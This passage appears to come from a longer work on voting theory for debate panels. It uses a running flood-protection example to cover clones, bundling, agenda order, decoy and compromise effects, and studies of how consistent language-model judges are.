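Delemazure examined 2,581 panels from an experiment on AI-assisted deliberation, in which five people ranked four statements that a language model had written from their opinions. At least one pair of perfect clones appeared in 36.5 per cent of the panels, compared with 17.3 per cent for randomly generated rankings. When just one of the five judges separated two statements, deleting either statement left the outcome essentially unchanged for 85 per cent of such pairs under instant-runoff, 83 per cent under ranked pairs, 73 per cent under plurality and 71 per cent under Borda.

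Losing statements often affected the result even when they weren't near-copies of the winner. Under plurality, deleting one of the losing statements would have changed the outcome on 26 per cent of the panels. The share was 22 per cent for Borda, 10 per cent for instant-runoff and 5 per cent for ranked pairs. Figure skating judges also produced many clones, but their competitions usually had clear winners, so deleting a competitor rarely changed the result.

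Nobody had written those statements to split a vote. A debater who adds a copy on purpose can wait for a close contest, so these percentages probably understate the risk from an adversary. Instant-runoff and ranked pairs still did better than plurality and Borda on this measure.

### Who decides that two answers are the same

The obvious alternative is to merge duplicates before the vote. But someone has to identify the duplicates, and a chair who does this alone gains considerable power over the agenda.

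One way to identify duplicate answers is to look for sets of clones in the judges' rankings, meaning answers that every judge ranks together with no other answer in between. Tideman finds this unsatisfying because a small change in the ballots can determine whether two answers count as clones, and hence which procedure the panel follows. The method may also group answers that have little in common. Berker and colleagues note that two extreme proposals from opposite sides are clones if every judge ranks them last.

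Software can instead compare the texts. Procaccia and colleagues measure similarity by the distance between embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's content. They keep near-copies on the list and give each answer a weight equal to the share of all possible answers that lie closer to it than to any other answer on the list. Adding a copy then mostly splits the original's weight between the two. In their Paris experiment, this kept the scores for food, art and romance roughly the same after they added the copies.

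However, their proof assumes that people choose almost at random between near-identical answers. That isn't true of the Borda example, where every judge ranks the copy below B. Suppose A has half the weight, B and its copy have a quarter each, and an answer's comparison with itself counts as half a win. Then A's weighted share of wins is 0.55 and B's is 0.575, so the copy still makes B win. If the judges had been evenly divided between B and its copy, B's share would have been 0.45.

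A debater could also exploit any measure of textual similarity by rewording a copy until it is no longer detected, or by phrasing its own answer to resemble a rival's. The two levees in the flood example are clones and differ by only a few words, but all three judges prefer the immediate one. A clerk who merged them and kept the slow version would remove the one the whole panel preferred.

For a fairer test based on Tideman's definition, the chair can ask before merging two answers whether any judge would rank another answer between them. A debater who opposes the merger would then have to give a reason for ranking one there. A judge who expects a serious flood within five years, for instance, might rank the immediate levee first, the buyouts second and the slow levee third. One such judge is enough to show that the levees are not clones for this panel.

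Debaters will sometimes exaggerate the differences between two answers to keep a useful duplicate on the list. If the voting rule is independent of clones, the chair can usually keep both, because a duplicate will probably do little harm, whereas a mistaken merger removes an answer altogether. If the chair does merge them, the judges should vote on which version to keep.

### Withdrawing an answer to help another

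In the nine-judge example, the debater defending the concrete wall could withdraw it and let the earth bank win. Bhaskar Dutta, Matthew Jackson and Michel Le Breton studied such decisions, called strategic candidacy, in 2001. In their model, as Berker and colleagues describe it, each candidate has preferences about who wins, likes itself best, and chooses whether to run. A voting rule is candidate-stable if no candidate can gain by dropping out when all the others are running.

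Dutta and his co-authors proved that in elections with at least three candidates, dictatorship, in which one voter decides the result, is the only candidate-stable rule that always elects a candidate whom every voter ranks first. The theorem places no restrictions on how the voters rank the candidates or how the candidates rank one another.

In the flood panel's cycle, if the rule chooses the levee (Z) when all three answers are on the list, withdrawing X makes the floodplain (Y) win, because Y beats Z. A debater who named X but prefers Y to Z therefore has a reason to withdraw X. Whichever answer the rule chooses, a withdrawal can change the result in the same way, because removing the answer that the winner beats leaves the winner against the one that beats it.

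Berker and colleagues get a more encouraging result when candidates care only about how close the winner is to them, measured by the smallest set of clones containing both. Running is then always at least as good for a candidate as dropping out, provided the voting rule is independent of clones. This result covers the two kinds of levee but not X, Y and Z, which are not clones.

Closing the list before the debaters learn how the judges lean would make withdrawal harder to use, but a debater who can predict the panel could still leave an answer off the list.

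### Several claims in one answer

An answer may also contain several proposals. Suppose a flood plan has three projects, P, Q and R, each of which protects one neighbourhood at everyone's expense. Each judge cares most about a different neighbourhood and values a set of projects at the sum of their individual values.

| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Vote for and against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | +3 | −1 | −1 | 1–2 |
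| Q | −1 | +3 | −1 | 1–2 |
| R | −1 | −1 | +3 | 1–2 |
| All three | +1 | +1 | +1 | 3–0 |

Each project fails alone, but the bundle passes unanimously. The panel compared it only with doing nothing, so the vote did not reveal a majority cycle. Judges 1 and 2 would prefer P and Q without R, which gives them +2 each, so the bundle is not a Condorcet winner. P alone beats that pair with the votes of Judges 1 and 3, doing nothing beats P, and the full bundle beats doing nothing.

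With the signs reversed, each project takes 3 from a different judge and gives the other two 1 each. Every project now passes by two votes to one, but a bundle of all three would be rejected unanimously because each judge would lose 1 overall. A panel that votes on the projects separately therefore adopts all three and leaves every judge worse off than if it had adopted none.

Bundles of factual claims raise a different problem, even with a single judge, because a bundle is true only if every claim in it is true. If a judge is 75 per cent sure of each of three independent claims, the probability that all three are true is only about 42 per cent, so the judge should accept each claim but reject the bundle. A debater could exploit this by summarising its rival's case as one large bundle while presenting its own claims one at a time.

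### Trading votes without a bundle

Judges can sometimes get the benefits of a bundle by supporting one another's projects in turn. Fischbacher and Schudy tested this in *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*, with payoffs double those in the table (+6 for one member of a three-person committee and −2 for the other two). Members voted on the three proposals one after another, couldn't communicate, and joined new groups at random for each of 12 rounds. If everyone is selfish, every proposal should fail, because nobody gains by supporting someone else's proposal in the last vote, so nobody can count on a reward for having helped earlier.

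The 225 participants, mostly students, traded votes. When the order was random and the ballot secret, members who would lose money from the first proposal still voted for it 35 per cent of the time. With open voting, they did so 67 per cent of the time. When a chair set the order, the figures rose to 45 per cent with a secret ballot and 75 per cent with open voting. Support fell sharply for later proposals. Even with a chair and open voting, members who would lose money from the third proposal voted for it only 28 per cent of the time.

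Chairs put their own proposal first 61 per cent of the time and last only 8 per cent. The member whose proposal comes last risks paying for the other two and getting nothing back, whereas a bundle gives all three members their benefits at once. Secret ballots make trading votes harder, which here reduced the committee's total payoff, because each proposal that passed raised it by 2. The participants were people playing for money, and AI judges might behave differently. But a designer who asks judges to vote on parts in sequence should decide in advance whether they may see one another's votes.

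### Choosing what goes in each bundle

An agenda setter who wants a whole programme adopted can put it to the vote as one proposal or divide it into several. Odilon Câmara and Jon Eguia call this choice "slicing and bundling".

She may do best by bundling only some of the projects. Suppose P and Q stay as in the table, but R is replaced by a new project, V, worth +1 each to Judges 1 and 3 and −3 to Judge 2. If the panel votes on each project separately, only V passes. If it votes on all three together, the bundle fails by two votes to one, because it is worth +3 to Judge 1 but −1 to each of the others. If she bundles only P and Q, the pair passes because it is worth +2 each to Judges 1 and 2, and V passes separately with the votes of Judges 1 and 3.

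Of the five ways to package three projects, only this one gets all three adopted. Each vote passes with a different majority, but two of the three judges end up worse off than if the panel had done nothing. This works only if the setter knows the judges' preferences and the judges consider each package without regard to the next. A setter who can revise later packages after seeing earlier votes has even more power.

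A simpler use of bundling is to attach an unpopular proposal to a popular one. Suppose every judge values the popular proposal at +3, while the unpopular one is worth −2 to two judges and +1 to the third. The unpopular proposal would fail by itself, but the two together pass unanimously. Someone reviewing the verdict might take that as unanimous support for each proposal.

### Dividing the question

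Many assemblies let members ask for separate votes on the parts of a motion. Separate votes would defeat the unpopular attachment, but they would also defeat the three neighbourhood projects that every judge would accept together. If each judge's gains and losses from the projects were reversed, separate votes would produce the outcome that everyone rejects. Splitting a motion can therefore help or harm even when each judge's view of one part does not depend on the others.

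Dividing the question can mislead badly when the parts depend on each other. Suppose the floodplain plan requires the town to breach an old bank and restore the wetland behind it. Every judge values doing both at +4. Breaching the bank alone would flood farmland and is worth −6, while restoring a wetland that no water can reach is worth −1. If the chair divides the question, judges who consider the breach by itself will vote against it and then against the wetland, so the panel will reject a plan that all its members support.

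Splitting a question can also produce a combination that nobody wants. Suppose the levee and the buyouts are each worth +2 to every judge if the town does only one, but −1 if it does both, because it would be paying to protect houses it had emptied. Judges who receive the two measures on separate ballots, and assess each by itself, will approve both. If they vote on one after the other, they will reject the second once they have adopted the first, so the order determines which one the town gets.

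Single-subject rules, which many American state constitutions impose on legislation, limit what a proposer can combine. They work best against attachments that are obviously unrelated. If the subject is "flood protection", an agenda setter can still combine P and Q and leave V for a separate vote. A narrower subject, such as "construction on the river bank", might force the panel to separate the breach from the wetland, so whoever defines the subject controls part of the agenda.

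When parts interact, the panel can vote on complete combinations. Two parts give only four combinations, including doing nothing, but ten give 1,024, so the panel needs a way to decide which parts it can safely separate. Before the vote, the chair could ask each judge whether adopting or rejecting one part would change their view of another, and keep together the parts that any judge names. A debater defending an unpopular proposal will claim that it is inseparable from a popular one. The opponent should then ask what would go wrong if the town adopted the popular part alone. Under the wetland plan, doing so would flood a farm.

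## Checking whether the list changes a single judge's preference

In the examples so far, each flood judge already has a ranking, and the options on the list don't change it. Voting theory makes the same assumption. It covers how a rule should combine the judges' rankings, but not how to check whether the judges have rankings at all.

A judge can fail to have a consistent ranking in two ways. Under menu dependence, the preference between two answers changes with what else is on the list. Judge 2 might prefer the buyouts (X) to the immediate levee (Z) when the panel considers only those two, but prefer Z to X once the slow levee (W) is added. Under intransitivity, the judge sees only two answers at a time, yet prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. A judge can have either fault without the other, so each needs its own test. We can test for menu dependence by asking about the same pair while changing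 the other answers on the list, and for intransitivity by asking about every pair on its own.

If judges are menu-dependent, the table of pairwise majorities from the flood example no longer predicts what the panel will choose from a longer list. Intransitivity is a separate problem that a ranked ballot hides, because the judge has to break the cycle somewhere to produce a ranking and the ballot doesn't record where.

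### Decoys and middle options

Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto described the attraction effect in 1982. Suppose people are choosing between two options, each better than the other in some respect, and a decoy is added that is worse than one option in every respect but better than the other in at least one. People then tend to choose the option that beats the decoy more often. The slow levee could serve as such a decoy because it is a worse version of the immediate levee but, unlike the buyouts, doesn't require anyone to move. A judge torn between the immediate levee and the buyouts can easily see that the immediate levee is better than the slow one, and may favor it for that reason.

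No set of fixed rankings can produce this result, because adding an answer can't increase the number of judges who rank an existing answer first. Economists call this property regularity. It is useful for checking a panel because a violation shows up in the totals even if each judge sees only one list.

The compromise effect is the tendency to favour the middle option. In *Choice in Context* (1992), Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between a $170 camera and a $240 one, and the choices split evenly. When another group could also choose a $470 camera, 57 per cent took the $240 model, 22 per cent the cheapest and 21 per cent the most expensive. A debater who wants a four-metre levee instead of a three-metre one could therefore try adding a six-metre proposal, without expecting anyone to adopt it.

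Later experiments suggest that the attraction effect is fragile. In *The Limits of Attraction* (2014), Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin found it mainly where the options were short lists of numbers, such as a price and a quality score. It tended to vanish when people saw pictures or tasted the products. In the same year, Sybil Yang and Michael Lynn reported that only 11 of their 91 attempts to produce the effect gave a reliable result. Huber, Payne and Puto replied that nobody should expect it when people already have firm preferences or fail to notice that one option dominates the decoy. That defence is fair, but it means the effect is a risk in fewer situations. A judge who compares scores in a summary table, much as a shopper compares numbers, is probably more exposed to it than one who has read two long arguments about resettlement.

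### The same possibility in one piece or several

The wording of a single answer can itself affect how people judge it. Tversky and Derek Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, asked Stanford students to estimate the chance that a randomly chosen death in the United States was due to various causes. The average estimate for "natural causes" was 58 per cent. Other students gave separate estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, which together cover the same deaths. These estimates averaged 22, 18 and 33 per cent, a total of 73 per cent.

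Tversky and Koehler's explanation is that people judge descriptions of events, and each description calls up a certain amount of support. The judged probability that A rather than B is true is

*P*(A, B) = *s*(A) / (*s*(A) + *s*(B)),

where *s* stands for support. If A amounts to "A1 or A2", and the two can't both happen, then spelling out the parts gives at least as much support as the single description: *s*(A) ≤ *s*(A1) + *s*(A2). The parts remind people of possibilities they would have overlooked. Suppose "the levee fails" and "the levee holds" each have a support of 2. The judged chance of failure is one half. If "the river overtops the levee, seeps under it or breaks through it" raises the support for failure to 3, the judged chance becomes 60 per cent, with no new evidence.

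Craig Fox and Robert Clemen (2005) found a related pattern, partition dependence, in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*. People who have to spread probability over a list of possibilities start from equal shares and adjust too little. If the list has two entries, "holds" and "fails", they start by giving failure a probability of one half, but if failure is divided into three entries, they start at three quarters. Unlike the reminder that Tversky and Koehler describe, this effect depends on the number of entries in the list.

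A debater can use both by listing the rival's risks one by one and describing its own in a single phrase. Each listed risk makes the rival's answer seem more likely to fail, since any one of them would be enough. This is the opposite of the trick with bundles of factual claims, where a debater gains by making the rival defend a whole bundle at once, because each added claim makes it less likely that all of them are true.

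Unpacking a possibility can also make it seem less likely than the undivided description does. Steven Sloman and colleagues showed in 2004 that this can happen when the description names unusual examples followed by "or any other". For example, a debater who warns of levee failure and names burrowing badgers as a cause may make the failure seem less likely than if they had named no causes.

### Verdict menus in mock trials

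Juries are the best-studied panels that choose from a list someone else wrote. Neil Vidmar (1972) gave 168 mock jurors the same homicide case and one of seven lists of verdicts, with 24 jurors per list. Every list included "not guilty".

| Guilty verdicts on the list | First-degree murder | Second-degree murder | Manslaughter | Not guilty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-degree | 11 | – | – | 13 |
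| Second-degree | – | 20 | – | 4 |
| Manslaughter | – | – | 22 | 2 |
| First- and second-degree | 2 | 22 | – | 0 |
| First-degree and manslaughter | 7 | – | 16 | 1 |
| Second-degree and manslaughter | – | 11 | 13 | 0 |
| All three | 2 | 15 | 5 | 2 |

When the only guilty verdict available was first-degree murder, 54 per cent of the jurors acquitted, compared with 8 per cent when all three guilty verdicts were available. A lawyer who can keep a lesser charge off the list, or put one on it, can evidently greatly influence whether the defendant goes free. The United States Supreme Court addressed this issue in *Beck v. Alabama* (1980), ruling that a state may not impose a death sentence if it barred the jury from considering a lesser offence that the evidence supported.

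Yet this result can occur without menu dependence. A juror who ranks manslaughter first, acquittal second and first-degree murder last will acquit on one list and convict on another without changing that ranking. The last two rows are a better test. Without first-degree murder on the list, 11 jurors chose second-degree murder and 13 chose manslaughter. With it, the split was 15 to 5. Only two jurors chose first-degree murder, but second-degree murder, now the middle guilty verdict, gained four. Adding a verdict can't increase support for another if jurors' rankings are fixed, but with only 24 jurors in each group, the gain could easily be due to chance.

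Mark Kelman, Yuval Rottenstreich and Tversky (1996), in *Context-Dependence in Legal Decision Making*, designed a better test. All their participants read about the same killing and chose a verdict. One group chose among involuntary manslaughter, voluntary manslaughter and murder, and the other among voluntary manslaughter, murder and murder with special circumstances. Both lists included voluntary manslaughter and murder, but murder was the harshest verdict on the first list and the middle one on the second. People chose murder over voluntary manslaughter more often when murder was in the middle.

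Jurors with fixed rankings along a scale of severity should have moved the other way. Removing involuntary manslaughter would send its supporters to voluntary manslaughter, the next mildest verdict, and adding a harsher kind of murder could only draw people away from ordinary murder. The researchers also found what they called contrast effects, where an option is chosen more often when a similar but clearly inferior one is also available, as in the attraction effect. Participants decided alone from short written cases, so it is unclear how much of the shift would remain after a trial and a jury's deliberation.

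A larger Scottish study did include deliberation. Scottish juries could then acquit by finding the charge "not proven" or the accused "not guilty", and the two verdicts had the same legal effect. Rachel Ormston and colleagues (2019), in *Scottish Jury Research*, ran 64 mock juries with 969 people and concluded that removing "not proven" might incline more jurors towards conviction in finely balanced trials. The two acquittals would be interchangeable to a juror who cared only about what happened to the accused, but some jurors evidently cared what the acquittal implied. A chair who deletes an answer because it "comes to the same thing" as another may move some judges to the opposite answer.

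The order of the options affects a judge's choice even if the list stays the same. In *Considering the Harshest Verdict First* (1986), Jerald Greenberg, Kipling Williams and Mary O'Brien told some mock jurors to consider the verdicts from harshest to most lenient and others to start with the most lenient. Those who started with the harshest returned harsher verdicts. Jury instructions have to mention one verdict before the others, so somebody always chooses an order.

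### One more option for an AI judge

An AI judge can answer the same question thousands of times without fatigue or any record of its previous answers, so researchers can measure menu dependence in a single judge directly. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) measures it in Jev, a commercial model that takes a text and a list of options and returns a probability for each option. The researchers registered their hypotheses before the first measurement and made 299,463 calls.

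The tasks were classification problems, such as deciding what a bank customer's message is about. For each text, the researchers took the correct label and the wrong label that Jev found most plausible, asked Jev to choose between those two, and then asked again with a third option added. They measured the log-odds, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two labels' probabilities. A shift of 0.10 turns an even split into roughly 52.5 to 47.5, and a shift of 0.36 into roughly 59 to 41. If Jev rated each option on its own merits, the third option could take probability from both labels but would not change their ratio.

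| Added option | Typical size of shift | Average shift towards the correct label | Top choice changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label from a distant topic | 0.20–0.23 | +0.05 | 5.6% |
| Random label from the same set | 0.20–0.21 | +0.03 | 5.8% |
| Label similar to the correct one | 0.26–0.31 | +0.01 | 5.3% |
| Label similar to the wrong one | 0.24–0.32 | +0.10 | 5.4% |
| Paraphrase of the wrong one | 0.43–0.52 | +0.36 | 14.7% |

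The shifts cover the two main sets of questions, and only texts for which both labels had a real chance of being chosen. The last column covers all the banking questions. Jev's answers also vary when nothing changes. Run-to-run variation in the same comparisons was 0.15 to 0.17, and repeating an identical question changed the top choice about 1 per cent of the time. The researchers subtracted this variation to get the typical sizes in the table.

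Even a news topic offered as a possible subject for a bank customer's message, to which Jev gave at most 0.1 per cent of the probability, moved the odds between the other two. It pushed them up on some texts and down on others, which is why the average shift is so much smaller than the typical one. On close questions the consequences were more serious. Among the texts where both labels had a real chance, a distant, random or similar option changed the top choice in 14 to 16 per cent of cases, and a paraphrase in 31 per cent. (Some of the changes may be switches from the wrong label to its own paraphrase, which scored above the original wording a quarter of the time.)

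The direction of Jev's shifts resembles what psychologists call the similarity effect in people, where a new option draws choices from the one it is most like. Adding an option similar to the wrong label took probability from that label and so moved the odds towards the correct one. An attraction effect would have made the wrong label look better. Adding a paraphrase of the wrong label moved the odds in the same direction, but more strongly. The correct label's probability fell only from 65.6 to 64.0 per cent, while the paraphrase took about a third of the combined probability of the wrong label and itself. This resembles the vote-splitting that clones cause under plurality rule, but within a single judge.

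Similarity doesn't explain everything, though. An option resembling the correct label should have hurt it, but Rajput and colleagues found no detectable harm when that option came last on the list. When it came first, the odds moved towards the correct label by 0.10. These results rule out attraction to a merely similar option. The study didn't test a true decoy, which is plainly worse than one answer but not the other, or an option that turns one answer into a compromise.

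A debater can exploit either effect by adding an answer to the list. Adding a weak version of the debater's own answer helps if judges are prone to the attraction effect, while adding a good imitation of the rival's answer helps if they are prone to the similarity effect. The imitation is more likely to work on a judge like Jev.

Longer lists shifted the judge's preference more. When the list was padded with unrelated options, the typical shift grew from 0.26 with four options to about 1.0 with 255, enough to move a probability of 70 per cent to anywhere between about 46 and 86. Putting as many as 128 other questions into the same call had no measurable effect, so the shift came from options competing within one question.

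To remedy this, the researchers asked a separate yes-or-no question about each option, which almost eliminated the dependence on the list. But picking the option with the highest "yes" probability gave the right answer 8.7 percentage points less often than asking Jev to choose from the list. Seeing the alternatives together apparently helps a judge tell them apart, but also lets one option affect the judge's preference among the others.

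A designer can't assume that one judge's figures apply to another. Jev is one model that sorts short texts into labels a few words long, and each text has a correct label. A language model that reads a debate about flood protection has far more information, which could make it steadier, but there is no correct answer, which could make it less steady. Of two other systems in the same experiment, one that scores every option independently barely moved (0.01 to 0.03), while a small language model with all the options in its prompt moved by 0.70 to 1.10.

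### Compromises on moral questions

Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, used questions closer to those a debate panel might face. They collected 307 moral dilemmas, each with two courses of action, then added a compromise that kept something from both sides and a "reframed" answer that changed the terms of the conflict, for instance by bringing in someone the dilemma had left out. Human participants and 15 language models chose both from the original pair and from all four answers.

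When people had written the two new answers, human judges chose one of them 60.4 per cent of the time and the models did so 41.0 per cent of the time. When GPT-5 had written them, the human rate was almost the same, at 62.2 per cent, but the models' rate doubled to 82.0 per cent. GPT-5's rate rose from 45.1 to 90.2 per cent, and the rate for models from other companies rose by about as much.

The two sets of answers belonged to different dilemmas, so part of the gap may come from the dilemmas themselves. GPT-5's answers may also have been better. Expert evaluators generally rated model-written alternatives above human ones, though they found GPT-5's less practical than those of some other models. But if quality explained the whole gap, the human judges should have noticed it too. A debater could gain an advantage with AI judges by having a language model draft the middle option. A designer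 could limit that advantage by including some human judges, or at least by having every answer rewritten in one style before the vote.

As with Vidmar's acquittals, a large shift to the new answers does not prove menu dependence. A judge who thinks the compromise is best can choose it and still rank the two original answers as before. To test whether that ranking changed, the experimenters would have had to ask which of the original two the judge preferred while the compromise was also on the list. The same caution applies to a human experiment that Choi and colleagues cite, in which Guzmán and colleagues (2022) gave 1,745 people dilemmas about war and 71 per cent chose an intermediate answer at least once. That shows that people like compromises, but the compromise effect is the more surprising finding that people choose an answer more often when a more extreme one is added beyond it.

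### One judge, three comparisons and a cycle

Kenneth May, whose theorem on majority rule was discussed with the two-answer case, also ran an early experiment on intransitivity. In 1954 he reported asking 62 students to choose between hypothetical marriage partners who differed in intelligence, looks and wealth. Each candidate beat one rival on two of the three qualities and lost to the other on two. Seventeen students chose in a cycle. Anyone who always picks the candidate who is ahead on more qualities will do the same, just as a panel of consistent judges can, because each quality counts as one vote.

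An AI judge might do the same with certainty, speed and disruption in the flood case. It may also contradict itself because its answers are unstable. A judge that decided each of three pairs by tossing a fair coin would produce a cycle a quarter of the time, since two of the eight possible sets of results are cycles. Any reported rate of cycles should be compared with that figure.

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had two OpenAI models compare chatbots' replies to a standard set of instructions, taking three chatbots at a time. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were intransitive on 4.0 per cent of the instructions when the three chatbots differed clearly in quality, and on 8.5 per cent when they were about equally good. For the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, the rate was between 20.9 and 22.9 per cent whichever chatbots it compared, which is close to the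 rate expected if it had chosen at random.

Much of this was position bias, a tendency to favour the reply in a certain place in the prompt. On more than 96 per cent of instructions, at least one of GPT-3.5-Turbo's three preferences changed when the replies swapped places. GPT-4-Turbo was much steadier, and asking it about each pair in both orders and averaging the results gave 17 to 44 per cent fewer intransitive cases than using one random order. But it still produced some cycles on instructions where the order of the replies made no difference. In those cases, a different consideration seems to have decided each pair, as it did for May's students.

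Asking the judge to reason step by step before answering reduced position bias but increased intransitivity. Allowing it to declare a tie increased both. A checklist of criteria helped slightly. Both models are several generations old. A current model would probably do better, as GPT-4-Turbo did better than its predecessor. The increase in cycles when replies are closely matched is less likely to have disappeared, and answers that reach a debate panel will often be closely matched.

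*ELSPR*, by Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), reports a much higher figure of 67.96 per cent for Qwen2.5-Max, a large model from Alibaba, but it measures something different. The researchers had the model compare seven replies to each question, two at a time, and counted the share of replies that were part of any loop. If a judge ranked seven answers perfectly except that it preferred the seventh to the first, all seven would be in a loop and the score would be 100 per cent, although only 5 of the 35 possible groups of three would form a cycle. Yu and colleagues also treated a preference that reversed with the order of the replies as a tie, and a tie can complete a loop. The figure is therefore a poor guide to how often verdicts are inconsistent, though it is a useful warning of how many replies a single inconsistent verdict can affect in a longer list.

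The researchers also tried to reduce the loops by training small judges on Qwen2.5-Max's verdicts, using either all of them or the roughly 80 per cent left after removing those that conflicted with a consistent ordering. This filtering reduced the share of replies in loops from 64.3 to 50.5 per cent, while removing a random fifth of the verdicts made little difference. Agreement with human judges rose only from 66.5 to 67.1 per cent. A judge can therefore become considerably more consistent without becoming much better, and where the original loop reflected a real conflict between considerations, this training hides the conflict.

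The method for turning a model's output into a verdict can matter more than the choice of model. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) had GPT-4o and a much smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, judge the same replies by several methods. The table gives the share of groups of three replies with intransitive results when the judges explained their reasoning first.

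| How the verdict is obtained | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Compare each pair in both orders and combine the stated verdicts | 2.6% | 23.4% |
| Compare each pair in both orders and average the probabilities behind the verdicts | 0.7% | 4.0% |
| Score each reply separately and compare the full range of likely scores | 0–0.6% | 0–0.1% |

If a judge's stated verdict changes when the order of the replies changes, the result is a tie. Wang and colleagues count the judge's preferences as intransitive if reply A beats B and B ties with C, but A only ties with C. The averaged probabilities preserve which reply the judge favored and by how much, so exact ties are rare. Most of Llama's apparent incoherence therefore came from discarding this information.

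Giving each reply a single score, such as its average, rules out cycles because scores can always be ranked from highest to lowest, but the judge can still be wrong. On one benchmark, GPT-4o picked the better reply in 88.0 per cent of cases when it scored replies separately and in 90.5 per cent when it compared them directly, while Llama did better with separate scores (79.3 against 74.2 per cent). GPT-4o's loss from separate scoring is smaller than Jev's, but in both cases a strong judge gains from seeing the answers side by side.

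### A test to run before the panel votes

A designer can check an AI judge for both faults using the answers and arguments it will judge. The counts below are for the four flood answers.

1. Ask about each pair alone, in both orders. This takes 12 prompts. Then look for cycles among the six preferences.
2. Show three answers at a time and ask for a ranking, or for a probability for each. The four possible groups of three, each in all six orders, take 24 prompts. Compare the judge's preference between X and Z when Y is present, when W is present and when neither is. A bare first choice isn't enough, because a judge who picks W has revealed nothing about X and Z.
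3. Go back to the pairs, but describe one answer in parts. "Buy out the houses at greatest risk" might become "buy out the riverside cottages, the trailer park and the other houses at greatest risk". Unpacking each answer in turn against its three rivals, in both orders, takes another 24 prompts.

The unpacked version must not contain anything new, and the opposing debater is the best person to check this. Because the unpacked version will also be longer, the designer should test an equally long description that doesn't divide the answer. If that description changes the judge's preference just as much, length is the cause.

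The wording of the question needs to vary as well, because a test that uses only one wording may measure the effect of that wording instead of the judge's preference. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had models choose between two numbers, two baby names or two invented cities, using 50 paraphrases of "Which of these two do you prefer?". Small changes in wording altered which features of an item the models favoured, often for no reason the researchers could see. The effect of order also varied, with Claude Haiku 4.5 choosing the first of two baby names 82 per cent of the time and GPT-5 Mini choosing the first of two cities only 39 per cent of the time.

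Every prompt should run at least twice, because a judge that varies from run to run will show shifts and cycles even if the list has no effect on it. Rajput and colleagues give a simple correction for judges that report probabilities. Let *d* be the shift in log-odds between the pair alone and the pair with a third answer present. Let *m* be the difference between two identical runs with the pair alone, and *n* the difference between two identical runs with the third answer present. Then compute

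*d*² − (*m*² + *n*²) / 2

for each pair. Random variation adds to *d*² the variance of both measurements, and the average of *m*² and *n*² is an estimate of exactly that amount. If *d* is 0.5, *m* is 0.1 and *n* is 0.3, the result is 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.20, and its square root, about 0.45, is the estimated shift. For a single pair the result can easily be negative, so the designer should average over many pairs before taking the root. The same calculation works for unpacking.

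When a judge gives only a verdict, the designer has to compare how often it prefers X to Z under each condition, which takes many more runs. If the judge is evenly divided, chance alone can produce a gap of 20 percentage points with 50 runs per condition. Detecting a shift of 5 points takes about 800 runs per condition. Tests for cycles also need to be repeated. A cycle that runs in the same direction each time reflects how the judge weighs the answers, but one that appears only some of the time is probably noise.

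Human judges remember the answer they just gave, so this procedure won't work on a human panel. The designer can instead randomly split a larger pool of similar judges into groups, give each group a different list, and check whether any answer gets a larger share of first choices when the list is longer. With groups of 24, the size Vidmar used, a share near one half would have to rise by almost 30 percentage points to stand out from chance. Few panels have enough members to form groups that large, so the test is better run on recruits before the real judges see any list.

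## Choosing which pairs are voted on, and in what order

Suppose the flood judges pass both of these tests, so that each has a ranking of the four answers and keeps to it whatever else is on the list. Suppose also that the list is closed and the judges vote sincerely. The chair still has to choose which answers to compare, and in what order. Legislatures commonly use the amendment procedure or the successive procedure, sports competitions use knockouts, and people who test language models often compare every model with one fixed rival. With four answers, each of these formats needs at most three votes, but they don't all lead to the same verdict.

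### The advantage of entering last

Under the amendment procedure, the panel votes between the first two answers on a list, then between the winner and the next answer, and so on until the list runs out. The winner of the last vote is the verdict. *Parliamentary Voting Procedures* (Bredereck, Chen and colleagues, 2015) reports that the United States Congress and the parliaments of Finland, Sweden, Switzerland and the United Kingdom use this procedure.

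The agenda setter who led the flood panel from the immediate levee (Z) to the slow one (W) used this procedure with the order Z, Y, X, W. The panel never voted on Z against W. Someone who read how each judge voted couldn't tell that all three prefer Z to W, because the same three votes are possible if every judge prefers W to Z.

The other three answers can win too.

| Order | Survivor of each vote | Verdict |
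|---|---|---|
| Z, Y, X, W | Y, X, W | W |
| W, Z, Y, X | Z, Y, X | X |
| X, W, Z, Y | W, Z, Y | Y |
| Y, X, W, Z | X, W, Z | Z |

In all four orders, each answer beats the one before it. The chair only has to decide where in the cycle to start.

Swapping the first two answers doesn't change the result, so four answers have 12 distinct orders. Y wins in five of them, X in three, Z in three and W in one. The winner enters last in nine of the 12 and third in the other three. An answer in the opening pair never wins because it would have to beat all three others, which only a Condorcet winner can do, and there is none here.

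When judges vote sincerely, moving a winning answer later in the order never makes it lose. Suppose the chair swaps the winner with the answer right after it. Before the swap, the winner beat the survivor of the earlier votes and then beat that next answer. After the swap, those two meet first, and the winner beats whichever one is left. A debater who can influence the order should therefore ask for the last place, though this makes no difference if there is a Condorcet winner.

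Nicholas Miller proved in 1977 that an answer can win under some order if and only if it belongs to the top cycle. Once a member of the top cycle enters the voting, only another member can beat it, so no answer outside the cycle can win. Any member can win, because a top cycle with more than one answer always contains a loop that passes through every member once. The chair can order the votes along that loop so that the chosen answer wins, as in the table. "Spend nothing", which every judge ranks last, would lose wherever it came in the order.

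### Accepting or rejecting one answer at a time

Under the successive procedure, the panel votes yes or no on each answer in turn, and the first one that a majority accepts is the verdict. If the panel rejects all the others, the last answer wins by default. Bredereck and colleagues list France, Germany, Norway and Spain among the many European countries whose parliaments vote this way. A sincere judge accepts an answer only if they prefer it to every answer still to come.

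The order Z, Y, X, W again elects W, the slow levee. Only Judge 1 ranks Z above the other three, so the panel rejects it. Only Judge 3 ranks Y above both X and W, and only Judge 2 prefers X to W, so the panel rejects Y and X too.
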